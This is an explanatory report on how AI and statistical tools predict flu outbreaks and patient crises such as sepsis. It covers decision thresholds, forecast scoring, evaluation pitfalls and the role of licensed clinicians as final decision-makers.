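# Clinicians as final decision-makers when AI predicts outbreaks and medical crises

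## What the tools predict and what clinicians decide

Prediction tools in medicine are programs that estimate how likely a future health event is. Some forecast events across a city or country, such as how many people hospitals will admit with influenza in a given week. Others use the vital signs, laboratory results and notes in a patient's medical record to calculate the probability that the patient will develop sepsis, deteriorate on the ward or attempt suicide. Developers build many of these tools with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past cases, though older statistical methods remain common. An estimate usually has no legal force of its own. Somebody has to act on it, and the law mostly reserves clinical actions for a licensed clinician, who is legally authorised to make certain clinical decisions within a defined scope of practice.

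### Forecasts for populations, flags for patients

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a project that combines models from different contributors into a single flu forecast. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* lists university groups, the California health department and at least one independent modeller among the contributors. In November 2026 the combined forecast put national flu admissions for the week ending 28 November between 8,300 and 34,400, according to RTTNews' *CDC Warns Of Rising Flu Activity Across US As Hospitalizations Increase* (2026). The top of the range is about four times the bottom, so a hospital network that staffs for the middle may still have far too many or too few staff.

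An outbreak forecast doesn't identify individual patients, so doctors can't use it to decide how to treat someone. Officials can act on it by opening extra beds, moving staff or urging the public to get vaccinated. CDC wrote its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) for "health officials and decision-makers", and drew on expert opinion as well as past data and scenario models, so the prediction also involves some human judgment.

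Even with a tool that predicts flu surges, officials must still choose to warn the public, as the autumn of 2026 showed. In October, WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) described a new tool for predicting flu peaks up to three weeks early. A month later, Goodman's *The CDC stays quiet on flu as an early season catches* (2026) reported that flu had arrived weeks earlier than expected and caught many Americans unprotected, at a time of year when they would normally hear constant reminders about vaccines. RTTNews noted that the agency still advised people to get vaccinated.

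Patient tools estimate the risk to an individual patient. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, for example, presents a model that uses continuous physiological readings to predict delirium, a sudden state of confusion, in intensive care patients. The doctor or nurse responsible for the patient acts on the result, perhaps by reviewing sedative drugs, looking for an infection or checking on the patient more often.

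Most American doctors now use AI, though mainly for reading and paperwork. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, asked physicians which of 17 uses of AI they had brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81% as the share who "use AI in their practices", but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common use, at 39%; only 17% reported help with diagnosis. Among physicians who thought AI prediction of health risks and treatment outcomes was relevant to their work, 41% already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. The answers are self-reported, and doctors may well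 not count a risk score that runs inside the hospital's record system as AI they use.

### From a probability to an act

A predicted risk of 30% means that about 30 of every 100 patients with that score will have the event. This holds only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Even with perfect calibration, the clinician still has to decide what to do about the risk.

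The standard way to close the gap is a short piece of decision theory, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has, or will have, the disease. Let *P* be the profit from treating someone who has it and *L* the loss from treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected profit exceeds the expected loss:

*pP* > (1 − *p*)*L*

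Rearranged, *p* must be greater than *L*/(*L* + *P*). That fraction is the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which someone acts.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a risk threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX detects existing disease rather than forecasting it, but the step from probability to action is the same. The researchers measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, which is 95% when doctors miss a cancer, 15% when they find and treat one, and 5% when they operate unnecessarily on a benign tumour. Finding a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points and an unneeded operation adds 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. By this calculation, a woman with a 30% risk is well above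 the threshold.

Other people weigh the outcomes differently. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider the choice between advanced and conservative surgery for the same tumours. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced possible thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5. Given the same correct risk estimate of 30%, a clinician using the 5% threshold would therefore choose advanced surgery for the woman, and one using the 40% threshold would choose conservative surgery.

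Some of that spread should reflect differences in what patients value. A woman who still hopes to have children may see the loss of an ovary differently from one who does not. Wynants and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse person might set the threshold as low as 1%. They add that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' values matter more. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the original threshold model did not explicitly take the decision-maker's values and preferences into account. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose thresholds after talking to clinical experts and patient groups, and not to expect one threshold to suit everybody.

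A high probability also does not establish that treatment would help. A patient may be almost certain to die within days because no treatment works any longer. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues argue that a developer cannot conclude from good statistical performance alone that a model should guide surgery, because that also depends on the harm each kind of error does.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. On a ward, software might estimate that a patient has an 18% chance of sepsis within six hours (prediction) and propose antibiotics (recommendation). A doctor then orders the drug (decision), and a nurse starts the drip (execution). A hospital could in principle automate any of these steps and leave the others to people.

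### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Once someone has set a decision threshold, a few proportions describe how well the tool sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share the tool flags among patients who go on to have the event. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among patients who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. This measure is closest to a clinician's situation, because she sees the flag before she knows the outcome.

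All of these move with the threshold, which is why Wynants and colleagues object to talk of "the" sensitivity of a model. Their results for ADNEX show the trade:

| Decision threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is, and when the event is rare, clinicians see mostly false alarms even from a fairly accurate tool. In the ADNEX data, 41% of the women had cancer, a very high proportion. If a tool with the sensitivity and specificity in the bottom row ran on 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom were going to develop sepsis, it would flag about 15 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Only 13% of its flags would be right.

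### Four life-altering decisions

A life-altering decision is one about a single patient that is hard to reverse or has grave consequences. Detention, emergency treatment, the allocation of scarce beds and the refusal of insurance cover can all meet this definition, but ordering another blood test does not. A prediction contributes something different to each of these four decisions.

Involuntary psychiatric detention takes away the liberty of someone who may have committed no offence. A tool might estimate the chance that a patient will attempt suicide in the coming month, but the legal criteria for detention are wider. They typically include a mental disorder and a risk of harm to the patient or others, and often the lack of any less restrictive option. In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 permits detention for assessment for up to 28 days, normally on the recommendations of two doctors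 and an application from a specially approved professional, often a social worker. A false positive means detaining someone who would have come to no harm, and staff can rarely identify these patients afterwards because detention may have changed the outcome.

Sepsis leaves clinicians far less time to decide. The body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and in severe cases delay raises the risk of death, so doctors often start antibiotics and fluids before laboratory tests can confirm anything. Needless treatment does less harm than a missed case, but antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, injure the kidneys and encourage resistant bacteria, and fluids can overload a weak heart. There is no time at the bedside for a long discussion of values. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer a continuous probability to a label, but they accept that in emergencies a simple high-risk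 group with a recommended action makes deciding easier.

When intensive care beds or ventilators run out, as they did in some hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, a clinician or a triage committee decides who gets one, and the patient who goes without may die. A tool that predicts survival can rank the candidates. Whether the bed should go to the patient most likely to survive, the sickest patient or the one who arrived first is an ethical question that more accurate predictions would not settle. Scarcity also changes the trade-off in setting the threshold, because a false positive then takes a place from someone who needs it.

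When an insurer refuses cover, it formally refuses only to pay, and the person who decides may never meet the patient. If the patient cannot pay either, treatment may never start or may stop halfway. The American Medical Association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* claims that health plans increasingly use AI and opaque algorithms to deny, reduce or end cover, often with data that lag behind clinical science. The association wants a physician to make the final call. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the association's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, also opposes "autonomous or semiautonomous AI systems" as substitutes for physician review. Doctors have a stake in both the payments and the authority to decide, so this is one party's account of what insurers do.

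### Licence, certification and scope of practice

A licence is official permission to practise a profession. Doctors get theirs from state medical boards in the United States and from the General Medical Council in the United Kingdom. Specialist certification shows that a doctor has completed training in a field such as psychiatry or intensive care and has met its standards, usually by examination. In the United States, private boards issue certification and the law generally does not require it. A licensed doctor there may practise in almost any field, although hospitals and insurers often insist on certification. Specialist status carries more legal weight in the United Kingdom, where a doctor must be on the General Medical Council's specialist register to hold a permanent consultant post in the National Health Service.

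Scope of practice is the range of acts that a licence covers. A registered nurse may give an antibiotic but usually may not prescribe one. A nurse practitioner, who has further training, may prescribe independently in some American states and only under an arrangement with a doctor in others. Two licensed clinicians who see the same sepsis alert can therefore differ in what they may lawfully do about it.

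Legislators who want a human to decide usually require that person to hold a licence, for practical reasons. Anyone can look up a licence in a public register, and the body that granted it can suspend or withdraw it, so the holder has something to lose. Requiring a certified specialist would fail at night and in small hospitals, where none may be on duty and the alert cannot wait. Software holds no licence, so it cannot be the decision-maker under a licence rule. The AMA draws a similar boundary in *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, which separates AI as a tool for supporting care from the practice of medicine.

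The weakness of this approach is that a licence certifies only general fitness to practise. A dermatologist and an intensive care specialist in the same American state hold the same licence, so hospitals have to decide which kinds of work each doctor may do and grant privileges accordingly. A licence also does not show that its holder can interpret a prediction tool. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians reported no training in AI from any source.

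### Three degrees of human involvement

A rule that a human must be involved can mean different things in practice. Under the strictest version, nothing happens to a patient until a clinician approves it. Clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care, ordinarily works this way. A looser version lets the system act while a clinician supervises. For example, the software might order antibiotics itself, and a doctor watching the ward's alerts could cancel the order. In an even looser version, people only review overall performance, for example by checking each month how many patients the system treated needlessly and how many it missed. They may then change the threshold or switch the system off, but too late to help the patients whose cases they reviewed.

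Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the common label "human-in-the-loop" for people's active involvement in a system's decisions, and recommend it for clinical decision support. They call supervision "human-on-the-loop" and confine it to low-risk work, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. Their "human-in-command" means people keep ultimate authority over a system. In their example, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the AI's predictions about safety in a trial, which is close to case-by-case approval and different from a review of overall performance.

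An autonomous system completes a clinical act without a clinician approving that case, so the term covers both software that people supervise live and software whose results they check only in aggregate. Hospitals have a reason to want such systems because, as Kandikatla and Radeljić concede, human review can delay urgent medical decisions. Approval also protects patients only if clinicians properly examine each case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead clinicians to approve cases without properly examining them.

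## How outbreak forecasts are made and tested

American hospitals admitted 13,682 people with laboratory-confirmed flu in the week ending 21 November 2026. CDC published the count on 30 November, later than usual because of Thanksgiving, and its FluSight forecast predicted between 10,900 and 41,400 admissions for the week ending 12 December, according to International Business Times' *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump*. Forecasters always work from figures that are days old and may still change.

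### From hospital reports to a probability distribution

FluSight's contributors predict hospital admissions, which hospitals report to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network. Admissions are a steadier measure than reported cases, because case counts depend on how many people get tested. But admissions lag behind infections, since most people are ill for some days before they need a bed. Wastewater can show a rise earlier, and it includes infections in people who never see a doctor. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) tests several models on sewage data from 2022 to 2024, though only retrospectively, on weeks whose outcomes were already known. However, rain dilutes sewage, and the concentration of virus doesn't directly show how many beds will be needed. Search data arrive fastest, but people also look up flu symptoms when flu is in the news.

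Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, showed how inaccurate estimates from search data can be. Researchers at Google and CDC compared 50 million common search terms with CDC's past figures for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. They reported in *Nature* in 2009 that the resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures in a season held back for testing, and were available a week or two sooner. The tool estimated current flu levels, which is easier than forecasting future ones. It still underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about double CDC's figure.

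Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple model that used only slightly old CDC figures was more accurate. With 50 million candidate search terms and only a few years of weekly data, some terms were bound to match the flu data by coincidence, such as searches about high-school basketball, which also rise in winter. A model that combined the searches with CDC's figures did better than either alone, so the searches did contain some information.

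The first count of hospital admissions for a week is often wrong. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) compared first and final counts of COVID-19 admissions in US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. The latest figure available to forecasters later changed by more than a quarter in 18% of cases, and by 1% or less in only 20%.

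If delays are regular, forecasters can correct for them. If hospitals reported 80% of their admissions by the first release in past weeks, a first count of 800 suggests a final count of about 1,000. The true share varies from week to week, so a careful model also treats the 1,000 as uncertain. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) lists incomplete first reports and a lack of history among the main difficulties of that season. The admissions data begin in 2020 and the pandemic distorted the first two seasons, so models had effectively two seasons to learn from.

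The model then projects the corrected figures forward. A statistical model looks for patterns in past numbers, such as the usual time of the peak. A machine-learning model can fit more complicated relationships in the same numbers. A mechanistic model represents transmission itself. In one common version, the expected number of new infections on day *t* is

*I*ₜ = *R*ₜ(*w*₁*I*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*I*ₜ₋₂ + …)

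Here *R*ₜ is the average number of people each infected person infects, and the weights *w*, which add up to 1, describe how infectious a person is on each day after infection. Infections grow when *R*ₜ stays above 1. The forecaster estimates *R*ₜ from recent data and makes an assumption about how it will change. The forecaster then converts infections into admissions using the share of infected people who need hospital care and the usual delay before they arrive.

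More complex models are not always more accurate. In KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective* (2026), Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University said he built his model on three simple patterns: seasonal viruses return at about the same time each year, neighbouring states have similar epidemics, and a small season in one state usually means a small one elsewhere. He was promoting his own model, but he said its success had surprised him too, because forecasters used to spend much of their time tuning complex models to one disease in one place.

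Hubs that collect forecasts ask for a distribution because a single number would hide the uncertainty. A team might run its model 10,000 times with slightly different assumptions and sort the results. The value that 90% of the runs fall below is the 90th percentile. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the format used by the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a joint project of CDC and the University of Massachusetts. Each team submits a median and 11 intervals. The narrowest interval should contain the outcome 10% of the time, and the widest 98% of the time.

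### Combining several models

Forecasters call a combined forecast an ensemble, and FluSight's ensemble uses the median of the teams' forecasts. If five teams put the 90th percentile for a state's admissions at 300, 320, 350, 400 and 900, the ensemble uses 350. The mean would be 454, mostly because of the team that forecast 900.

Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose *n* models have no overall bias, each has an error variance of *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The error variance of their average is then

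*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging ten models with independent errors cuts the variance by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance by only 45%, and adding more models of the same kind could never cut it by more than half. Forecasting teams mostly use the same hospital data, so one bad report can cause errors in many of their forecasts at once. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) analyses such correlations among COVID-19 models and recommends considering models' independence as well as their accuracy when building ensembles.

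### Scoring a forecast

Hubs score the intervals. Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of an interval, *y* the number later observed, and *α* the probability that the forecast leaves outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The interval score is the width, *u* − *l*, plus a penalty if the interval misses:

- (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*)(*l* − *y*) if *y* falls below *l*
- (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*)(*y* − *u*) if *y* lies above *u*

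Lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives an 80% interval of 100 to 200 admissions and hospitals admit 230 people. The score is the interval's width, 100, plus a penalty of 10 (2/0.2) times the miss of 30, for a total of 400. A team that gave an interval of 50 to 250 would score only its width, 200. If hospitals had admitted 150 people, the narrower interval would have scored 100 and the wider one 200.

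A team gets the best expected score by reporting what it actually believes. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 to the width, but it saves 10 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. The change is worthwhile as long as the team thinks there is more than a 10% chance of an outcome above *u*, so the best upper end is the team's honest 90th percentile. Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting gives the best expected result. According to Bracher and colleagues, FluSight's scoring was improper until the 2018–19 season because it gave credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it.

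The weighted interval score (WIS) combines all of a team's intervals with its median, *m*. For *K* intervals it is

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + Σ(*αₖ*/2)ISₖ] / (*K* + ½)

where ISₖ is the score of interval *k*. The weight *αₖ*/2 cancels the multiplier in the penalty, so a miss by 30 admissions adds 30 to the sum at every level. If both teams in the example had a median of 150 and submitted only their 80% interval, the narrower forecast would have a WIS of (40 + 40)/1.5, or about 53, and the wider one (40 + 20)/1.5, or 40. The result is in admissions, and for a forecast with no intervals it is simply the distance between the median and the outcome.

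A forecast gets a better WIS for being close to the outcome, which suits hospital planning. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of bed need when the outcome is 190. Their 95th percentiles are 118 and 128, both far too low. The first forecast is more spread out, so it does better on the older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to exactly 190. The second has the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), and a hospital that had prepared for its 95th percentile would have had ten more beds than one that had done the same with the first.

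Coverage, a simpler check, is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's intervals. It corresponds to calibration in tools for single patients. A model's 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes, but the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University found in its *season summary 2025* that most flu models fell short of that level, which suggests overconfidence. Good coverage alone is weak evidence that a forecast is useful, since a team could achieve it with very wide intervals.

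Evaluators also compare forecasts with a simple baseline. FluSight's baseline, which requires no knowledge of epidemiology, predicts that admissions will stay at last week's level and bases its uncertainty on past changes. Evaluators divide a model's WIS by the baseline's, and a result below 1 means the model did better.

### Why forecasts must come before the outcome

Scores are trustworthy only if teams commit to their forecasts in advance. Someone who already knows how a season went can try 50 models and report the best, even without meaning to cheat. The hubs prevent this by collecting forecasts every week and storing them publicly. The organisers also have to commit to how they will score the forecasts. For the 2015–16 season, they chose beforehand which version of the flu data would count as final, as *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*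 describes.

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested whether FluSight would have done better by giving more weight to teams with good recent scores. They tried six weighting methods on three past seasons. In each season, at least one method had a better national score than the plain median of the teams' forecasts. But the best method of 2022–23 did 11% worse than the plain median in 2023–24, and the best method of 2023–24 did 8% worse in 2024–25. The researchers concluded that the plain median may be preferable for now.

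The COVID-19 hub, which opened in April 2020, was forecasters' largest real-time test. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Of the 27 individual models with regular submissions, about two-thirds were more accurate than a naive baseline, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors in forecasts 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in forecasts one week ahead.

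Flu results are similar. Six of 23 models did better than the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline did better than nine of the 28 models that qualified, while the ensemble did better than all but one. The ensemble has also kept a clear lead over the baseline in national forecasts, as these figures from Frutos and colleagues show:

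| Season | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Ensemble's 50% coverage | Ensemble's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 44.2% | 90.7% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 70.2% | 91.7% |

The ensemble's error was 26% to 44% lower than the baseline's. The ensemble's 95% prediction intervals were too narrow every year, most of all in 2022–23, when flu arrived early.

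Forecasts are weakest when admissions change direction. CDC found that the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in November 2023 and the fall in January 2024, and that coverage across models was lowest in the week of the peak. Hospitals probably need forecasts most at these times. A season's average score can hide this weakness because almost any sensible model does well in quiet weeks.

No one type of model has consistently been the most accurate. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) looked at ten seasons up to 2024–25. Statistical models generally did best in the years when FluSight predicted flu-like illness, but not consistently since it switched to hospital admissions. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams also tended to be more accurate the longer they had taken part. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast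 ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* covers a newer European hub for 26 countries. Over two winters, the hub's ensemble scored better than the baseline and the individual models in most countries and rounds.

### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, people wrote the models that these hubs compare. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that writes them automatically. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, rewrites a forecasting program, and the system runs and scores the new version. A search procedure then selects which versions to develop further. Researchers can also give the system ideas from published work, including other teams' descriptions of their methods.

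The Google researchers tested the system on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, the system chose a model based on performance in the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, about 11% better than the CDC hub ensemble's 29. The test was retrospective and used data as of 1 May 2025, whereas the teams whose forecasts make up the CDC's ensemble had worked from the first, unrevised reports.

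Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts and sorted them by how much the last available figure was later revised. Where the revision was 1% or less, Google's forecasts and the CDC ensemble's were equally accurate. Where it was more than a quarter, Google's error was 31% lower. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of the difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of Google's advantage came from information that no forecaster had at the time. They acknowledge that matching CDC's ensemble would still be impressive for an automated system.

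Google then entered a revised version in the hubs for the 2025–26 season. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists the company among the contributors, so these forecasts, unlike the earlier ones, were made before the outcomes were known. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues' *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) reports that an ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or outperformed CDC's hub ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in infants and older people. Bracher and Funk, who had reason to be sceptical, say that it ranked first on the leader board for all three. The Turkish technology site Webtekno's *Google Yapay Zekâsı Gribe Yönelik Hastane Yatışlarını Tahmin Etmede Zirvede* reports that CDC ranked it first of 39 models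 for flu.

This is strong evidence that AI can write competitive forecasting software, but it comes from one season, and Bracher and Funk warn that relative performance can vary a lot over time. The system may also depend on the human teams more than its ranking suggests. In the earlier study, it reproduced eight of the teams' methods from short public descriptions. Six of its versions scored better than the originals, though this test was also retrospective.

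Other researchers use a language model as part of the forecast. PandemicLLM, which Du presents in *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, treats forecasting as a text problem so that the model can use information such as government policies alongside numerical data. Its published test used past COVID-19 data from US states. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how people change their contacts as an epidemic grows, then feeds the estimate into a conventional transmission model. The researchers made four-week forecasts from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020, which included a national lockdown.

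That test was also retrospective, which poses a problem particular to language models. The researchers withheld all later hospital admissions from the model, but they used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, and its training text almost certainly included accounts of how the pandemic developed. Forecasting an outbreak that has not happened yet avoids this problem.

### Testing an early warning when outbreaks are few

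Hub forecasts cover diseases whose cases are already counted. Early-warning systems scan news, official bulletins and doctors' reports in many languages for outbreaks that no one has recognised yet. HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital, picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. The alert was useful, but one success does not show how many outbreaks such a system misses or how often it raises false alarms.

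Developers usually test these systems on known past outbreaks. They feed in old reports in date order and measure how many days before the official notice the system would have raised an alert. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an AI platform that combines a language model's assessment of evidence with a pool of forecasting models. To test its timeliness, the researchers used 12 weeks of counts from an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, to forecast the next four weeks. The forecast rose before the official notice. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case study.

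Even detecting five outbreaks out of five would leave a lot of doubt about a system's reliability, because a system that detects only 55% of outbreaks would detect five in a row about one time in 20. False alarms are also common, as they are with sepsis alerts on a ward, because the event is rare. A system that checks 200 countries every week makes 10,400 checks a year. If 20 of these checks coincide with the start of a serious outbreak, and the system detects all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the other checks, only 16% of its alerts will be right.

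Researchers can test forecasts on more outbreaks by adding simulated ones to real background data. They then know exactly when each outbreak began, but the results are only as good as the simulation. A slower and more convincing method is to log every alert as it occurs and have analysts follow each one up. Some alerts will still remain unclear, because one that nobody confirms may be false or may concern a real outbreak in a place with no laboratory.

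### When a forecast reaches patients

Hospitals mainly use forecasts to decide how many staff and beds to prepare, and the median forecast is rarely the right level to prepare for. If being one nurse short does nine times as much harm as having one too many, the hospital should staff for the 90th percentile of forecast demand, because 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. A decision threshold for a single patient is calculated in a similar way. If the forecast's intervals are too narrow, a hospital that relies on them will run short more often than it planned to.

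Three weeks is enough time to change rotas or open a ward, but not to recruit and train nurses. To plan hiring, managers depend on longer-range outlooks, which are much less precise. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes that season's outlook as a set of possible scenarios, not a forecast. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak fell within the expected range, but the individual viruses did not behave as experts had expected. Timing also limits vaccination, because a flu vaccine takes about two weeks to work and a campaign that starts when the forecast turns upward will protect some people too late.

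A surge plan can affect patients who do not have the disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions dip* (2026) reports that some American hospitals postponed elective procedures in January 2026 to keep beds free during a severe flu season. Hospital managers decide how many operations can go ahead, and surgeons and other clinicians then judge which patients can safely wait.

If a shortage becomes so severe that hospitals cannot give everyone the usual care, an American state may activate crisis standards of care, which are plans prepared in advance for rationing staff, beds and equipment. Idaho's health department activated them statewide in September 2021, during a wave of COVID-19, at the request of a large hospital group. Officials normally act on a shortage that already exists, but they can also conclude from a forecast of further growth that transferring patients and borrowing staff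 will not be enough. Activation permits hospitals to use triage protocols, which are rules for choosing between patients.

The decision about each patient then often passes from the bedside doctor to someone else. Under New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators, the attending doctor examines the patient and sends the clinical findings to a triage officer or committee that has no direct contact with the patient. The officer or committee decides who gets a ventilator, based largely on a score of how badly six organ systems are failing. It reviews each patient after 48 hours and again after 120 hours, and may give the ventilator to someone else if the patient has not improved enough. This separation lets the attending doctor keep acting for her own patient without having to weigh that patient's needs against those of other patients.

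## How tools that predict a patient's medical crisis are tested

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a tool that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The tool scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score passed a level the hospital chose. Outside researchers have since tested this tool and its 2022 successor. At one hospital, the first tool's results ranged from very good to no better than chance, depending on which of its predictions the researchers counted. Anyone who tests a tool for predicting sepsis, cardiac arrest or sudden deterioration on a ward has to make similar choices about which predictions to count.

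### The outcome label

Before testing a prediction, researchers have to establish which past patients had sepsis and when it began. No single laboratory test can determine this, so they apply a rule to each patient's record, whose result is called the outcome label. Many use Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used it to test Epic's second model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They counted an infection as suspected if clinicians had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, the first around the time of the culture order.

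Under this rule, a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as a patient without sepsis. If the tool flags her, the test records a false alarm, even though hospitals buy the tool to catch cases like hers. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not include such patients.

Epic used billing codes as the labels for judging its first model. Hospitals assign these codes largely for payment, and they give little indication of when an illness began. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the model's outside testers called a definition based only on billing codes imprecise, though without disputing Epic's analysis.

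Even a careful label can put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A tool that correctly predicted sepsis four hours ahead would therefore have alerted them three hours after they would have started antibiotics. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

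### The prediction window

The prediction window is how soon the event must follow for a prediction to count as correct. Researchers can judge a tool once per patient, by checking whether the score ever crossed the alert level before sepsis began, or judge every score separately, by checking whether sepsis followed within a window such as four hours.

When Wong and colleagues judged the second model once per patient, 13% to 26% of its flags were right, depending on the hospital system. When they judged each score separately and counted only sepsis that developed within four hours, 2% to 4% were right. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, 21 to 35 to find one within 12 hours, and 4 to 8 to find one during the whole hospital stay.

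The choice also affects the most widely quoted measure of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect tool has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint on the same Epic model, reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay. If doctors go to the bedside for each alert, the per-prediction figure is closer to what they will experience.

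### When the tool learns from the clinician's suspicion

Clinicians often act on sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition. A doctor who suspects it may order a blood culture and start antibiotics, and these orders go into the record the tool uses to calculate its score. The score then rises because the doctor already suspects sepsis. This problem, which researchers call label leakage, makes a tool look accurate in a test even if it gives clinicians no new information.

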